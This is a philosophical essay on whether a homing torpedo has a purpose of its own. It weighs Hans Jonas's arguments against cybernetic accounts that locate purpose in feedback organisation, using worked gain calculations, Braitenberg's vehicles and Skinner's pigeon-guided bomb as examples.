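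The other ambiguity comes from borrowing the idea of a program from machines. An ordinary program is an artefact that somebody wrote for a purpose. Nahas objects that its purpose is extrinsic by definition, so a program cannot be the source of intrinsic purpose. In organisms, natural selection would have to take the programmer's place, but Mayr himself denied that natural selection sets goals. This problem does not arise for the torpedo, because people wrote its program, but for the same reason the program gives the torpedo no purpose of its own.

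Mayr might have replied that he never claimed to have found a purpose. In 1992 he said that he avoided the words "purpose" and "intention" when explaining the behaviour of animals and plants, because they bring in human psychology, and that "goal-directed" was strictly descriptive. If that is all he claimed, Nahas's objection does little to weaken his account. A program can help to explain why a torpedo reliably turns towards a noise, even if Jonas is right that no part of it wants to hit a ship.

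### Controllers inside controllers

The candidates that Jonas left out fail much as his own five did, partly because he was looking for a part that has the goal itself. A part can contribute to a goal without having it. A ship's cook helps get the passengers to New York even if he doesn't care where the ship is going, and so does his oven, which can't care about anything. Likewise, the amplifier may contribute to some purpose even though it has no interest in ships.

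Suppose an engineer still said that the purpose was in the controller, a small sealed box that receives the signals and operates the rudder. Jonas could open the box and repeat his survey. He would find resistors, a power supply and perhaps a memory chip, none of them directed at hitting the target. He could do the same with any smaller box the engineer pointed to inside the first.

Powers's theory raises the same question in a different form. He arranged control systems in layers, so that a higher system sets the reference values of the ones below it. A driver holds the car at 65 because he wants to be home by six, which in turn serves some further aim. The reference at the top still needs an explanation. In a torpedo, that explanation soon involves a designer or a crew outside the weapon. In an organism, we can trace the references through more layers inside it, but adding a higher controller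 does not explain what makes any controller's reference a purpose.

The regress can stop in two ways. The engineer might say that the purpose belongs to the whole controller and not to any of its resistors. But if a whole controller can have a purpose that its parts lack, Jonas needs a separate reason to deny that a whole torpedo can. Alternatively, someone might insist that anything with a purpose must have a part with that same purpose. That part would need a smaller part with the same purpose, and so on down to single electrons, which presumably have no purposes. By that rule, nothing made of parts, including a person, could have a purpose.

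Jonas did not accept such a rule, since he believed that living things have purposes. He used the survey as one stage of an argument and gave other reasons for denying that the torpedo as a whole has a purpose. But his conclusion then depends on those other reasons alone.

### The same survey of a pilot

The difficulty is clearest when we apply Jonas's method to a person who steers a torpedo by hand and certainly means to hit the ship. Suppose an investigator knew everything about the pilot's neurons (nerve cells). A neuron keeps different concentrations of charged atoms inside and outside its membrane. When it receives strong enough signals, gates in the membrane open, some of the charged atoms flow through, and a pulse travels to other neurons. The neuron would send the same pulse in a dish if an experimenter supplied the same signals. No single neuron's activity is directed at a ship,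 any more than an amplifier's is.

Unlike an amplifier, a neuron is alive, and it continually uses energy from food to restore the difference that each pulse runs down. Jonas might therefore deny that his third premise applies to it. But if being alive gives the neuron an end of its own, that end is to stay alive. The pilot wants to sink a ship, and his neurons would keep themselves alive in the same way if he wanted to miss. So the pilot's purpose is not in any of his neurons, and a survey of his parts has the same result as a survey of the torpedo's.

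Jonas had an answer, which Sachs draws from another essay in *The Phenomenon of Life*. Jonas imagined an observer who knows all the laws of physics, and nothing else, looking at a living thing. The observer could account for every particle but would have no reason to regard the organism as a single individual rather than a temporary gathering of matter. Jonas thought people can recognize it as an individual because "being living bodies ourselves, we happen to have inside knowledge". Similarly, the pilot knows his purpose from having it, not from examining his neurons.

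This is a reasonable thing to say about the pilot, and most people would accept it, but it means that Jonas's survey of the torpedo loses most of its weight as evidence. Suppose someone thinks a certain machine is as likely as not to have a purpose, and examines its parts from outside. On Jonas's account, the examination will not reveal a purpose whether or not the machine has one, so it gives the person no reason to change those odds.

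Jonas could reply that the two cases still differ, because the pilot can report a purpose from within and nobody has such a report from a torpedo. That is a good reason not to credit the torpedo with a purpose, but it doesn't show that the torpedo lacks one. Nobody has inside knowledge of a starfish or a maple tree either, yet Jonas believed that both have purposes, as we do. He held that "life can only be known by life", so living observers recognise in other living things what they know in themselves. This explains why he grouped the starfish with the pilot and left the torpedo out, but his argument now depends on the claim that only living things have purposes, and nothing in the survey of the parts supports that claim.

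Jonas thought that natural science had no room for purposes, so he rested their reality on phenomenology, the study of experience as we have it from within. Sachs adds that a biologist who accepted this could not settle by experiment whether bacteria have purposes. He thinks a scientific research programme should avoid depending on Jonas's phenomenology, and he looks for an account of purpose in the physical organisation of living things. With such an account, an investigator could hope to find a difference between the pilot and the torpedo by observing them from outside, but would have to examine more than each part on its own.

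The survey shows that no single part of the torpedo is sufficient for a purpose. The torpedo can't home without its hydrophones or its rudder, but either could lie on a bench for years without pursuing anything. This doesn't establish Jonas's stronger claim that the torpedo has no purpose, because the parts on the bench would be the same whether the torpedo had no purpose or had one that depended on how someone had put them together.

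## Purpose as a property of organisation

Jonas stated, and then rejected, the cyberneticians' answer to his survey of the parts. On this view, a purpose that is in no single part lies in the receptor, the effector and the coupling between them together, and so in the form of the machine's organisation. *Organisation* means how the parts connect and act on one another, as distinct from what each part is, so a crate of unassembled torpedo parts lacks a torpedo's organisation even if no part is missing.

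### Who placed purpose in organisation

Jonas attributed this view to cybernetics in general, but the paper that began the movement does not contain it. Rosenblueth and colleagues set organisation aside and defined purpose by outward behaviour, so they had no reason to locate purpose inside the machine.

Later in the same paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues do treat organisation as a limit on behaviour. To predict the path of a moving light, a machine needs both a photoelectric cell and a structure that can interpret what the cell registers. They thought that the organisation of the nervous system probably limits a rat's or a dog's predictions in a similar way. This makes organisation one of the causes of purposeful behaviour. Nahas likewise reads them as allowing that studying the inside can uncover preconditions for such behaviour, including sensors and effectors. But a precondition for a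 purpose is not the purpose itself.

The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts came much closer to the view that Jonas described. In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, they summed up a conference that had concluded that "activity in closed circuits" gives a machine an end, and that the particular end is determined by what the machine can compute from the differences it can detect. They traced the basic idea to the early Greek philosopher Thales, who held that the gods were in things and not behind them.

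A homing torpedo has a goal under the first of these answers, because its steering forms a closed circuit. Under the second, that goal is only to make the sound equally loud on both sides, as in Powers's theory.

The political scientist Karl Deutsch also built on the 1943 paper. In *Mechanism, Organism, and Society* (1951), he suggested that a better definition of feedback would refer to returning information instead of returning energy. He also reported that Pitts, in conversation, had defined a communications network as a set of physical objects that interact so that a change in some leads to a determinate pattern of changes in others.

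Pitts's definition would serve well for organisation in general because, unlike many definitions, it doesn't mention purpose. In a talk in December 1970, the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt pointed out that people had characterised biological organisation in terms of teleology since Aristotle. If "organisation" already means arrangement for a purpose, nobody can explain purpose by appealing to organisation.

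It is less clear that Wiener and Ashby held the view. The revised edition of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) has a chapter called "Organization as the Message". But in a passage that Steve Heims quotes in his introduction to the book, Wiener treats organisation as something people strive for, an "enclave" that they build against nature's tendency to disorder. People can aim at organisation whether or not their aims consist in it. Ashby's notebook entry on Sommerhoff suggests that the question interested him. But according to Berrisford's *Some commentary on Ashby's cybernetics*, a cybernetician who calls a system complex is referring to its lines of behaviour, not its material structure. This emphasises behaviour rather than the material or the connections.

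The anthropologist Gregory Bateson said that even the 1943 paper "reported on the formal character of seeking mechanisms" (quoted in Gaian Systems, *CCI 2.1. Organism and Artifact*). He could have meant the form of the circuit or only the form of the behaviour. Jonas was therefore describing a position that people held, but its clearest defenders were McCulloch and Pitts and, outside cybernetics, Nagel. Nagel held that a system is goal-directed because of how its parts are organised.

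### What the connections determine

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on organisation. In the model of a steering run, *k* is the fraction of the error that the steering removes at each step. No component of the torpedo has a *k* of its own, because it is the product of three quantities:

*k* = hydrophone sensitivity × amplifier gain × rudder response.

The sensitivity is the difference in signal, in some convenient unit, that the pair of hydrophones produces for each degree of error. The gain is the number by which the amplifier multiplies that difference. The rudder response is the number of degrees the torpedo turns in one step for each unit of amplifier output.

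Suppose these values are 0.1, 5 and 1, and a stationary ship lies 20 degrees to the left. The hydrophones produce a difference of 2 units, the amplifier turns this into 10, and the torpedo turns 10 degrees to the left. The error is now 10 degrees, and the next step reduces it to 5. The table compares this torpedo with three others. A minus sign means the ship is now on the right.

| Torpedo | Sensitivity | Gain | Rudder response | *k* | Error at successive steps |
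|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 20, 10, 5 |
| More sensitive hydrophones | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 20, −30, 45 |
| The same hydrophones, weaker amplifier | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 20, 10, 5 |
| As built, but with the hydrophone leads crossed | 0.1 | 5 | 1 | −0.5 | 20, 30, 45 |

More sensitive hydrophones ruin the steering here by making the torpedo overcorrect. It turns 50 degrees to correct an error of 20, which leaves the ship 30 degrees to its right, and then it overcorrects by even more. Cutting the amplifier's gain from 5 to 1 makes the torpedo home exactly as it did with the original hydrophones. Asking whether the sensitive hydrophones are the homing kind is therefore pointless, because the answer depends on the amplifier.

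In this model, the error shrinks whenever *k* is between 0 and 2. With *k* at 1.5, the torpedo overshoots but still homes, and its errors run 20, −10, 5. With *k* at exactly 2, it swings 20 degrees to either side for ever. McCulloch and Pitts described a similar limit for feedback in general. Every loop has a gain, which is the ratio of what returns after one trip round the circuit to the original disturbance. The feedback regulates only if it opposes the disturbance and the gain is less than one. This gain is measured round the whole circuit and differs from *k*, but like *k* it does not belong to any single part.

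Crossing the leads leaves every component unchanged and working as before, but it reverses the sign of the subtraction's result. The torpedo therefore turns 10 degrees away from the ship, and the error grows from 20 degrees to 30. Testing each component separately on a bench would not distinguish this torpedo from one that homes.

These figures hold only for small angles, because the difference between the signals cannot keep growing in proportion to the error. More realistically, the difference would follow the sine of the angle, which is greatest when the ship is directly to one side and falls to zero when it is straight behind. The errors of the torpedo with crossed leads then run roughly 20, 30, 44, 64, 90 and 118 degrees, and continue towards 180, where the torpedo's tail points at the ship. The swings of the torpedo with sensitive hydrophones and the original amplifier grow to about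 65 degrees to each side and stay at that size. McCulloch and Pitts had noted that growing oscillations can end in this way, unless they destroy the system first.

The leads are parts too, but whether they make the torpedo home on ships or avoid them depends on the rest of the circuit, which counts against locating the purpose in them. If the leads run through a plug, the fitter can make the torpedo avoid ships by replacing a straight plug with a crossed one. But if the fitter also reverses the linkage to the rudder, the two reversals cancel out, *k* returns to 0.5, and the torpedo homes with the crossed plug still in place.

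The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg used the same kind of change in *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments about simple carts. One cart has two light sensors at the front and two wheels, each with its own motor. The more light a sensor receives, the faster the motor connected to it runs. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, a lamp on the left speeds up the left wheel and the cart turns away from the lamp. If the connections cross, the cart turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it gets closer. So crossed connections make the cart pursue and the torpedo flee. Braitenberg called the cart that turns away a coward and the other one aggressive, although they differ only in which sensor drives which motor.

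When a system has several loops, the connections between them also determine which one takes control. McCulloch and Pitts gave the example of swallowing and inhaling, which would kill an animal if it did both at once, so one circuit has to be able to inhibit the other. The Mark 24 torpedo had a simple version of this, since its depth control could override homing.

More complicated arrangements may not produce any overall order of priority. McCulloch and Pitts reported that, at a certain level of hunger, almost all rats prefer food to sex, sex to avoiding pain, and avoiding pain to food. Each of the three mechanisms has a definite end, but nobody could rank the ends for the rat as a whole. The way the mechanisms connect also explains this, so a whole made of loops with goals need not have one overriding goal.

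### Whether behaviour reveals the organisation

If purpose belongs to organisation, the behaviouristic method of 1943 should have trouble finding it, because that method ignores internal structure. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, noticed that critics such as Taylor and Scheffler had attacked the method and the word "teleological", but that both sides of the debate largely accepted the concept of feedback "on more or less intuitive grounds".

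Intuition is a poor guide to what is inside a closed box. Suppose one box contains a plain amplifier with a gain of 5. Another contains an amplifier with a gain of 1,000 that subtracts 19.9 per cent of its output from its input. The overall gain of the second box is

1,000 / (1 + 1,000 × 0.199) = 5.

Apart from slight differences in timing, both boxes give the same output for the same input, though only one contains negative feedback. An engineer could tell them apart by opening them or by waiting for the components to age. If both amplifiers lost half their strength, the plain one's gain would fall from 5 to 2.5, while the gain of the one with feedback would fall only to about 4.98.

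Behaviour can provide evidence of feedback inside a box without proving that it is there. The 1943 method counts any outside event that changes the object as an "input", so a defender could propose heating the boxes until their components weakened. The steadier box would probably be the one with feedback, but a plain amplifier with heat-resistant components would be just as steady.

The homing torpedo is easier to investigate because its feedback loop runs partly outside the casing. Playing sounds to a torpedo in a tank shows how sound moves the rudder. Releasing the torpedo shows how the rudder changes its heading, and therefore the sound reaching the hydrophones. Together, these observations establish the whole loop without anyone opening the torpedo. They do not show whether the system connecting the hydrophones to the rudder is, for example, hydraulic or electrical.

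That suggests how abstract "organisation" has to be to explain homing. It has to mean the pattern in which quantities depend on one another, rather than the exact wiring, because torpedoes with different wiring home equally well. In a homing torpedo, the sound depends on the heading, the rudder on the sound, and the heading on the rudder. With organisation defined this way, the organisational view is closer to the 1943 view than it first appears. The two views still differ on boxes like the two amplifiers, which behave alike but have different patterns of dependence inside.

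### Where the organised system ends

The same external loop creates a difficulty for the view that the purpose is in the torpedo's organisation, because the circuit closes through the water and the ship's noise. McCulloch and Pitts called a feedback device "homeostatic" if it keeps some internal quantity constant, "servo" if something outside the circuit can alter its target value, and "appetitive" if the circuit passes through regions outside the system. Homing is appetitive in this sense, as is an animal's search for food. They added that such distinctions are "a bit arbitrary", since someone has to decide first what counts as the system.

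For the same reason, the sensitivity of 0.1 units per degree used to calculate *k* holds only for a particular loudness. If the steering responds to the plain difference between the two signals, a ship that produces half the difference at a given angle reduces the sensitivity to 0.05 and *k* to 0.25, and the errors run 20, 15, 11.25 degrees. If the ship stops its engines, *k* is zero and the error stays at 20. If the difference becomes five times as large, *k* is 2.5 and the torpedo swings wider with each correction, as it did with the more sensitive hydrophones.

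A torpedo could home well from a distance but start to swing from side to side as it approached, because the ship's noise gets louder, even though nothing on board had changed. Designers can prevent this with an amplifier whose gain falls as the sound gets stronger. Without one, *k* depends on the torpedo, the water and the ship together, so nobody could work it out from a complete description of the torpedo alone.

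One response is to enlarge the system. Heims says Wiener recognised feedbacks and larger systems that include the environment when he discussed human purposes. McCulloch and Pitts went further and treated organisms as possible links in closed paths that run through whole populations. They hoped long runs of data would show whether negative feedback accounts for the "purposive aspects" of group behaviour.

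Enlarging the torpedo's system has the odd result that the purpose of the attack would belong to a system that includes the ship under attack. If the ship's crew see the torpedo and turn away, they form a second loop, in which the torpedo's position affects the helm and the helm affects the distance between ship and torpedo. The enlarged system then contains one controller that steers the torpedo towards the ship's noise and another that steers the ship away from the torpedo, and it's hard to see what the whole system could aim at.

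It seems better to say that the torpedo is goal-directed and needs suitable surroundings to pursue its goal. A fish can't swim without water, but we don't say that the water swims too. The battery and wiring, which distinguish the torpedo from a drifting log, also give a physical reason to separate it from the sea.

The system that homes can extend beyond the torpedo's casing. Suppose a wire several kilometres long connects the torpedo to the submarine that fired it. The hydrophone signals travel back along the wire, and a circuit in the submarine compares them and sends commands to the rudder. If the connection is fast enough, *k* can be the same as before and the torpedo follows the same path. But the system that homes now includes the wire and the circuit in the submarine. If someone cuts the wire, the torpedo no longer homes, even though the torpedo itself is undamaged. The boundary of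 a control system depends on which connections do the steering, and it may not match the boundary of anything we would ordinarily call one object.

### A goal without an owner

Swapping two wires changes the heading the torpedo steers towards, although every component stays the same. Goal-directedness in the neutral sense can therefore be real and physical without being located in any single component.

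But a property of organisation need not be a purpose. In a note on networks, Deutsch cites a study of army ants that can trap themselves in a circular "suicide mill". Each ant has an impulse to resume the march, and the exchange of food binds it to the group. Together, these tendencies keep the column walking in a circle until most of the ants are dead. The circling is as real as homing and arises from how the ants act on one another, but nobody would call it the column's purpose.

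A defender of the organisational view would say that a homing torpedo differs from the mill because it corrects itself towards a definite state. That is a good reason to say that the torpedo has a goal in the neutral sense, but it doesn't show that the torpedo is a *subject*, an entity to which the purpose belongs. Nahas writes that Jonas and other European critics of cybernetics, despite their other differences, shared the objection that it left the subject out.

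It is easy to move from saying that a system has an end to saying that things can be good or bad for it, as McCulloch and Pitts did when they discussed a bird's egg. They first said that the kind of bird the egg will become is the end of an operation within the egg, and then that everything suitable to that end is good for the egg and everything else is evil for it. This may be true of an egg, which can live or die. But they also counted the steam-engine governor as a teleological machine, and a slow engine is not bad for the governor. The closed circuit explains why the governor has an end in their sense, but not how anything could be good or bad for it.

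An example from the 1943 paper shows how much the two claims can differ. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. The patient shows no obvious problem at rest, but when he is asked to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with a machine whose feedback overshoots, like the torpedo whose *k* is 2.5.

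The patient still means to drink while the water is spilling, so his purpose can't consist in the success of the loop that guides his hand. It is much harder to say what purpose the badly adjusted torpedo keeps when its loop fails. Its designers still want it to hit the ship, but nothing on board registers the swings as a failure.

Someone who thinks that purpose is organisation can reply that the patient's intention to drink is another pattern of activity, elsewhere in his brain. McCulloch and Pitts suggested something similar, noting that activity can persist in closed circuits of nerve cells after the stimulus has ended, and that an unmet need can remain active in a person until the next day. This reply may well be right, but it depends on a particular kind of organisation that the patient has and the torpedo lacks, not on negative feedback as such. Purpose in people could therefore be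 a property of organisation even if a torpedo has no purpose.

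## Whether the whole system is a subject

Even if purpose in people is a property of how they are organised, many organised wholes may have no purpose. Jonas argued separately that the torpedo as a whole has none, starting from the case of a torpedo with a person on board.

### A torpedo with a pilot

In December 1941 Italian navy divers rode slow torpedoes into the harbour at Alexandria, left the warheads beneath two British battleships and swam away. The divers wanted to sink the battleships. Nobody supposes that the torpedoes wanted this too, and the divers still wanted it after they had let go of them.

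In Jonas's thought experiment, a pilot steers a torpedo at a ship, and then an automatic device replaces him. Sachs and Nahas present the argument roughly as follows.

1. While a pilot steers the torpedo, the purpose of hitting the ship is his.
2. The motor, rudder and instruments are his tools, and they do not share his purpose.
3. A device that has no purpose takes over his steering.
4. The rest of the torpedo stays as it was.
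5. Replacing a part that has a purpose with a part that has none cannot give a purpose to the whole.
6. So the torpedo with the device has no purpose, either in a part or as a whole.

The first premise is easy to accept, because the pilot could climb out and keep his purpose. He might then pursue it by boarding another torpedo or rowing out to the ship with a mine. Jonas held the second premise even for a pilot who relies on mechanical receptors and motors, denying that man and vessel then merge "into one purposive whole". The third premise depends on Jonas's survey of the parts.

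Nahas describes a dilemma for the cyberneticians. If the automatic torpedo as a whole has a purpose because of how its receptor, effector and coupling work together, the manned torpedo as a whole should have one too, since it has the same arrangement with a man as the coupling. Most people would say instead that the purpose is the pilot's. But if the purpose belongs to whatever does the steering, it should be in the device that replaced the pilot, and Jonas thought he had already shown that it isn't there.

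### A car that follows a man

Rosenblueth and Wiener make almost the same substitution in their 1950 reply to Taylor, in a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*. A car follows a man "with the clear purpose of running him down", and they say that replacing the driver with mechanical controls makes no important difference to the analysis of the car's behaviour. McCulloch likewise reported that descriptions of an animal's appetitive behaviour and of a self-steering torpedo used the same terms where someone could indicate the goal.

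Jonas could agree that the car follows the same path whether a driver or a mechanism steers it. He disagrees with Rosenblueth and Wiener about whether the same behaviour is enough to establish the same purpose. Rosenblueth and Wiener spoke of the car as having the purpose in both cases. For Jonas, the driver has the purpose when a driver is steering, and nothing in the car has it when a mechanism is.

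Even a driver's purpose is hard to infer from behaviour over a short stretch of road. One driver may want to kill the man, another to frighten him and brake at the last moment, and a third to return his lost wallet. The three cars might move identically until the last few metres. Rosenblueth and Wiener could reply that we should watch for longer or change the circumstances, for example by having the man step behind a tree.

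However, the driven car and the automatic one behave less alike as we try more circumstances. If the engine fails, a driver who wants to kill the man may get out and run after him. If he sees that the man is his brother, he may stop. An automatic car with the usual sensors and controls does neither. So the pilot's ability to keep his purpose after he climbs out is partly a matter of behaviour, which an observer could see by watching what he does next.

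Suppose a fitter reverses the linkage between the controls and the torpedo's rudder. A pilot would turn away from the ship at first, then notice the mistake and move the controls the other way, keeping his original aim. A simple homing circuit would keep responding as before, so the torpedo would steer away from the ship, as it does with crossed wires, and would end up with a different goal.

This does not separate people from all machines. An engineer could build a device that reverses its output when it detects that its corrections are making the error larger. If someone moved that device to a torpedo with a reversed linkage, the torpedo would still home, so the goal would go with the device much as the purpose goes with the pilot.

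Jonas would still deny that the device had a purpose, because his objection doesn't depend on how well it steers. According to Nahas, he argued that describing the pilot in terms of inputs and outputs already assumes a purpose "interposed between them". A pilot keeps his craft steady for some further purpose, and matching his corrections exactly would not give a machine that purpose.

Rosenblueth and Wiener would disagree with Jonas most clearly about a machine that matched the driver in every test, including getting out and running. Their approach suggests that the machine would have the driver's purpose, and Jonas could still deny it. A simple homing torpedo does not come close to matching a pilot in this way, so one can accept that two things that behave identically have the same purpose and still conclude that the torpedo does not have the pilot's purpose.

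### Pigeons in a glide bomb

During the Second World War, the American psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to use pigeons instead of a pilot to guide missiles. *Pigeons in a Pelican* (1960) is his own history of this research, Project Pigeon.

In the first tests, at the University of Minnesota in 1940, a jacket held the pigeon still except for its head and neck. The bird moved its head to operate a motorised hoist that carried it up, down or sideways while the whole apparatus rolled towards a bull's-eye on a wall. It learned to reach any target within the hoist's range from any starting position, so its behaviour had the plasticity of a homing torpedo's. The bird and the hoist were also heading for the same place, because the bird could eat grain from the centre of the bull's-eye when it arrived.

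Skinner's later design changed where the pigeon got its grain. A lens projected an image of the target onto a translucent plate, the pigeon pecked at the image, and a few grains occasionally dropped onto the plate. Each peck briefly opened four air valves at the plate's edges, which let in equal amounts of air if the peck was at the centre. When the image moved even a quarter of an inch off centre, the pecks followed it, more air came in on one side, and the difference corrected the steering.

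The device was intended for the Pelican, a gliding bomb that steered with its wings. In June 1943 the US government's wartime research office gave the food company General Mills a contract to develop it, worth $25,000 according to MIT Technology Review. In one demonstration, a pigeon held the supposed missile on a particular street crossing in an aerial map for five minutes, although a pause of a second or two would have lost the target. By December, three birds together could make a simulator follow a target around a room.

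In January 1944, the research office refused to extend the contract. When Skinner's team appealed, a scientist predicted that the pigeons' signal would make the missile swing wildly and lose its target, as over-sensitive hydrophones would a torpedo. Skinner replied that the simulator had already steered well with the same kind of signal. Pigeons never guided a missile in combat, but the scientist's worry was reasonable for any such system, because even if a bird pecked perfectly, the missile could miss if the rest of the loop overcorrected.

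It is natural to say that a hungry pigeon pecking for grain wants the grain, although Skinner wrote about reinforcement rather than what the birds wanted. The pigeon doesn't want to hit the ship, since a hit would bring it no food and would kill it. MIT Technology Review reports that Skinner later replaced the grain with hemp seed. The bird then wanted a different food, but its pecks would have steered the bomb to the same place.

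Suppose a pigeon is steering a bomb towards a ship, and a hopper drops grain from time to time as long as the bird pecks the ship's image. The bird, the bomb and the navy can then succeed or fail separately.

| What happens | Pigeon gets grain | Bomb reaches the ship in the image | Enemy ship sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A fitter has crossed the air tubes | Yes, until the image leaves the plate | No | No |
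| The image shows a friendly ship | Yes | Yes | No |
| The hopper is empty | No | Yes | Yes |

Skinner's team trained the pigeons to keep pecking for minutes without food, so even with an empty hopper, a short flight could end in a hit before the bird gave up.

Project Pigeon counts against the view that things that behave the same way must have the same purpose, at least when the behaviour is only steering. A pilot, a pigeon and an electronic circuit might all steer a bomb along the same path to a ship. The pilot would be trying to sink the ship and the pigeon to get grain, but no one could tell that from the path.

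The bird-guided bomb also weakens Jonas's dilemma. It corrects its course towards the ship although the birds steering it are not trying to reach the ship, so the whole has a goal, in the neutral sense, that differs from its controller's purpose. A cybernetician can therefore say that the manned torpedo is goal-directed as a whole and that its pilot also has a purpose. These happen to coincide, which makes it easy to assume that the torpedo's goal is just the pilot's purpose. Jonas could reply that the bomb's goal comes from the people who trained the birds and so is still not the bomb's own.

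A 1942 scheme would have put a dog in a torpedo to listen for the faint sounds of a submarine and steer towards it. The idea came from a visitor to Skinner's department, whom Skinner remembered only as Victor, and every company Victor approached rejected it. If anyone had built the weapon, an engineer could later have replaced the dog with hydrophones and a circuit. That would have removed the dog's purpose, perhaps to earn a piece of meat, but the torpedo would still have homed. Jonas's version seems to remove more because the pilot it replaces wants to hit the ship.

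### Replacing the part that had the purpose

Jonas's fifth premise is that a purpose cannot appear in a whole when something without a purpose replaces a part that had one. The same principle fails for other properties, such as the ability to float. Suppose a flat steel plate rests on a large block of cork in a pond. The cork would float by itself, and the plate would sink without it. Now suppose someone removes the cork and welds steel sides onto the plate to make a boat. The boat floats, even though none of its steel pieces would float alone.

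Someone who reasoned like Jonas might ask why floating should now belong to the whole boat, including the plate, when the plate is the same as before. The sides changed the plate's relation to everything around it, so the steel now encloses air and displaces enough water to hold itself up.

The ability to find a ship can pass from a part to the whole in the same way. A pilot has this ability by himself, since he could find the ship from a rowing boat. When a circuit replaces him, only the assembled torpedo has it.

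These examples show that Jonas needs a reason why purpose should differ from floating or homing, but they do not show that a purpose appears in the torpedo. According to Sachs, Jonas's reason is that a torpedo can only be an instrument for someone's purpose, and that people have their purposes in light of what ultimately matters to them. If that is right, the torpedo has no purpose because nothing matters to it. But this reason would apply equally to a torpedo that never had a pilot, so replacing the pilot adds nothing to the argument.

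Given the thought experiment, anyone who thinks that the automatic torpedo has a purpose should still explain why it has one. We can explain why the steel boat floats by comparing its weight with the weight of the water it displaces. The corresponding explanation for the torpedo is that its sensors, circuit and rudder now do the steering that the pilot did. That explains why the torpedo homes, but it explains why the torpedo has a purpose only if having a purpose is just steering of that kind, which Jonas denied.

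### The lumberjack, the axe and the tree

Anyone who attributes the purpose to the whole system also has to say what that system includes. In Jonas's example of a lumberjack with an axe, only the lumberjack has the purpose of felling the tree. The axe is his tool, just as the torpedo is the pilot's tool.

In a 1971 essay reprinted in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), Bateson described a man felling a tree. Each stroke of the axe depends on the shape of the cut that the last stroke left, so the unit that corrects itself is the whole circuit of tree, eyes, brain, muscles and axe. Bateson thought that this circuit, and not the man alone, had the characteristics of a mind.

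*Bateson on thinking relatively* (Cole, 2018) quotes another passage from the book, which traces differences around the circuit. Differences in the cut face of the tree lead to differences in the man's retina, then in his nervous system and muscles, then in the flight of the axe, and so to new differences in the cut. An explanation of the next stroke would be incomplete if it left out any of these links.

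Bateson's account explains convincingly how the man controls the axe, and the loop it describes resembles the one that runs through a torpedo and the surrounding water. It is less convincing about who wants the tree down. The man is still trying to fell the tree if he swaps the axe for a saw. But if another man takes over the axe only to practise his swing, nobody is trying to fell the tree any more, even though the circuit has the same kinds of link as before. Bateson could correctly reply that the circuit did change, because it now runs through a different brain, but this also suggests that the purpose depends on the man in a way that it does not depend on the axe.

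Another of Bateson's examples, a blind man with a stick, shows why his circuits make poor subjects. Bateson asked whether the man's self begins at the handle of the stick, at the tip or halfway along. He thought the question made no sense, because the stick is a path along which information travels, and to explain how the man walks we need the street, the stick and the man together. But when the man sits down to eat lunch, we don't need the stick to explain his eating.

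The relevant circuit depends on which activity we want to explain, and it changes when the man does something else, though he remains the same individual. If he is walking to a café because he is hungry, one purpose connects the walk with the meal, even though different circuits control them. Jonas's way of dividing things up handles this better because it lets one individual take part in many circuits and keep the same purpose throughout.

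### Boundary, unity and lasting identity

This suggests that a single subject should have a boundary between itself and everything else, have parts that form a unity, and remain the same individual long enough to pursue something. A torpedo meets each of these conditions in some sense, though not always in the sense required for being a subject.

A torpedo's steel casing is an obvious boundary, but the casing of a manned torpedo also encloses the pilot without making man and machine one subject. The casing also seems to be the wrong kind of boundary, because a factory puts it there. Nahas recounts Jonas's view that an organism, by contrast, isolates itself from the rest of the world.

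Making one's own boundary is not enough to be a subject, however. The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, another critic of cybernetics whom Nahas discusses, described how a crystal grows from a small seed in a solution that contains more dissolved material than it can stably hold. The crystal forms its own surface and extends it for as long as the solution lasts, but nobody thinks it is a subject. Simondon pointed out that a crystal grows only at its edge and tends to use up the conditions for its growth, while in an organism the activity that forms the individual goes on throughout the body and preserves its own ability to continue. A torpedo does less than a crystal to make its own boundary, since its casing does not grow.

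It is harder to say what unity requires. The torpedo's steering is unified in the sense that one circuit combines the signals and one rudder responds. The Pelican's steering was unified in the same way, but it used three pigeons in the nose, each with its own lens and plate, and combined their pecks into a single signal. If each pigeon were on target 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least two of the three would be on target 97.2 per cent of the time. The group would then be more reliable than any one pigeon, but it would not have its own desire for grain.

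Skinner's team also considered what would happen if the bomb fell towards two ships and its three birds chose different ones. At least two birds would have to agree, so the apparatus could punish the third, which Skinner claimed would immediately switch to the majority's ship. The bomb would then follow a single course because three animals were pecking at the same thing. A human pilot who can't decide between two ships may steer badly, but he is one subject with two conflicting wishes. Agreement in steering therefore doesn't make several things into one subject, and it doesn't seem necessary for being one.

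The pilot's wishes are united because the same person has both and has to give one of them up. The simple homing torpedo has no equivalent. If there are ships on both sides, it turns towards the louder one. If they are equally loud, it may run straight between them with no error. The circuit responds to two equally loud ships off to the sides exactly as it would to one ship straight ahead, though someone watching might say that the torpedo could not make up its mind.

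In one sense, a torpedo has a lasting identity. It can spend ten years on a rack and still be the torpedo that left the factory. The navy would probably still list it as the same weapon after replacing its parts one at a time, though this would be partly a decision about how to keep records.

If a system is a subject that pursues something, what it does now must be connected to what it was trying to do before. A pilot who turns from one ship to a nearer one knows that he has given up the first. A simple homing torpedo turns towards a louder ship when one passes, but it keeps no record of the earlier ship. A more elaborate torpedo might store the sound of the first ship and ignore others, which would connect the stages of its run more closely. But a technician could replace the stored sound with another before launch, and the torpedo would then pursue the new ship just as persistently, without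 having abandoned anything.

People and animals can also change what they aim at without a technician altering them. According to Nahas, the French philosopher Georges Canguilhem thought that negative feedback was only part of a living system, which can also set itself new norms when its surroundings change. Simondon similarly held that a machine can adapt by changing its relation to its surroundings, while a living thing can also change its own internal structure. Some machines now adjust their own settings, so this criterion no longer cleanly separates machines from organisms. It still excludes the Mark 24, whose wiring stayed the same from launch to explosion.

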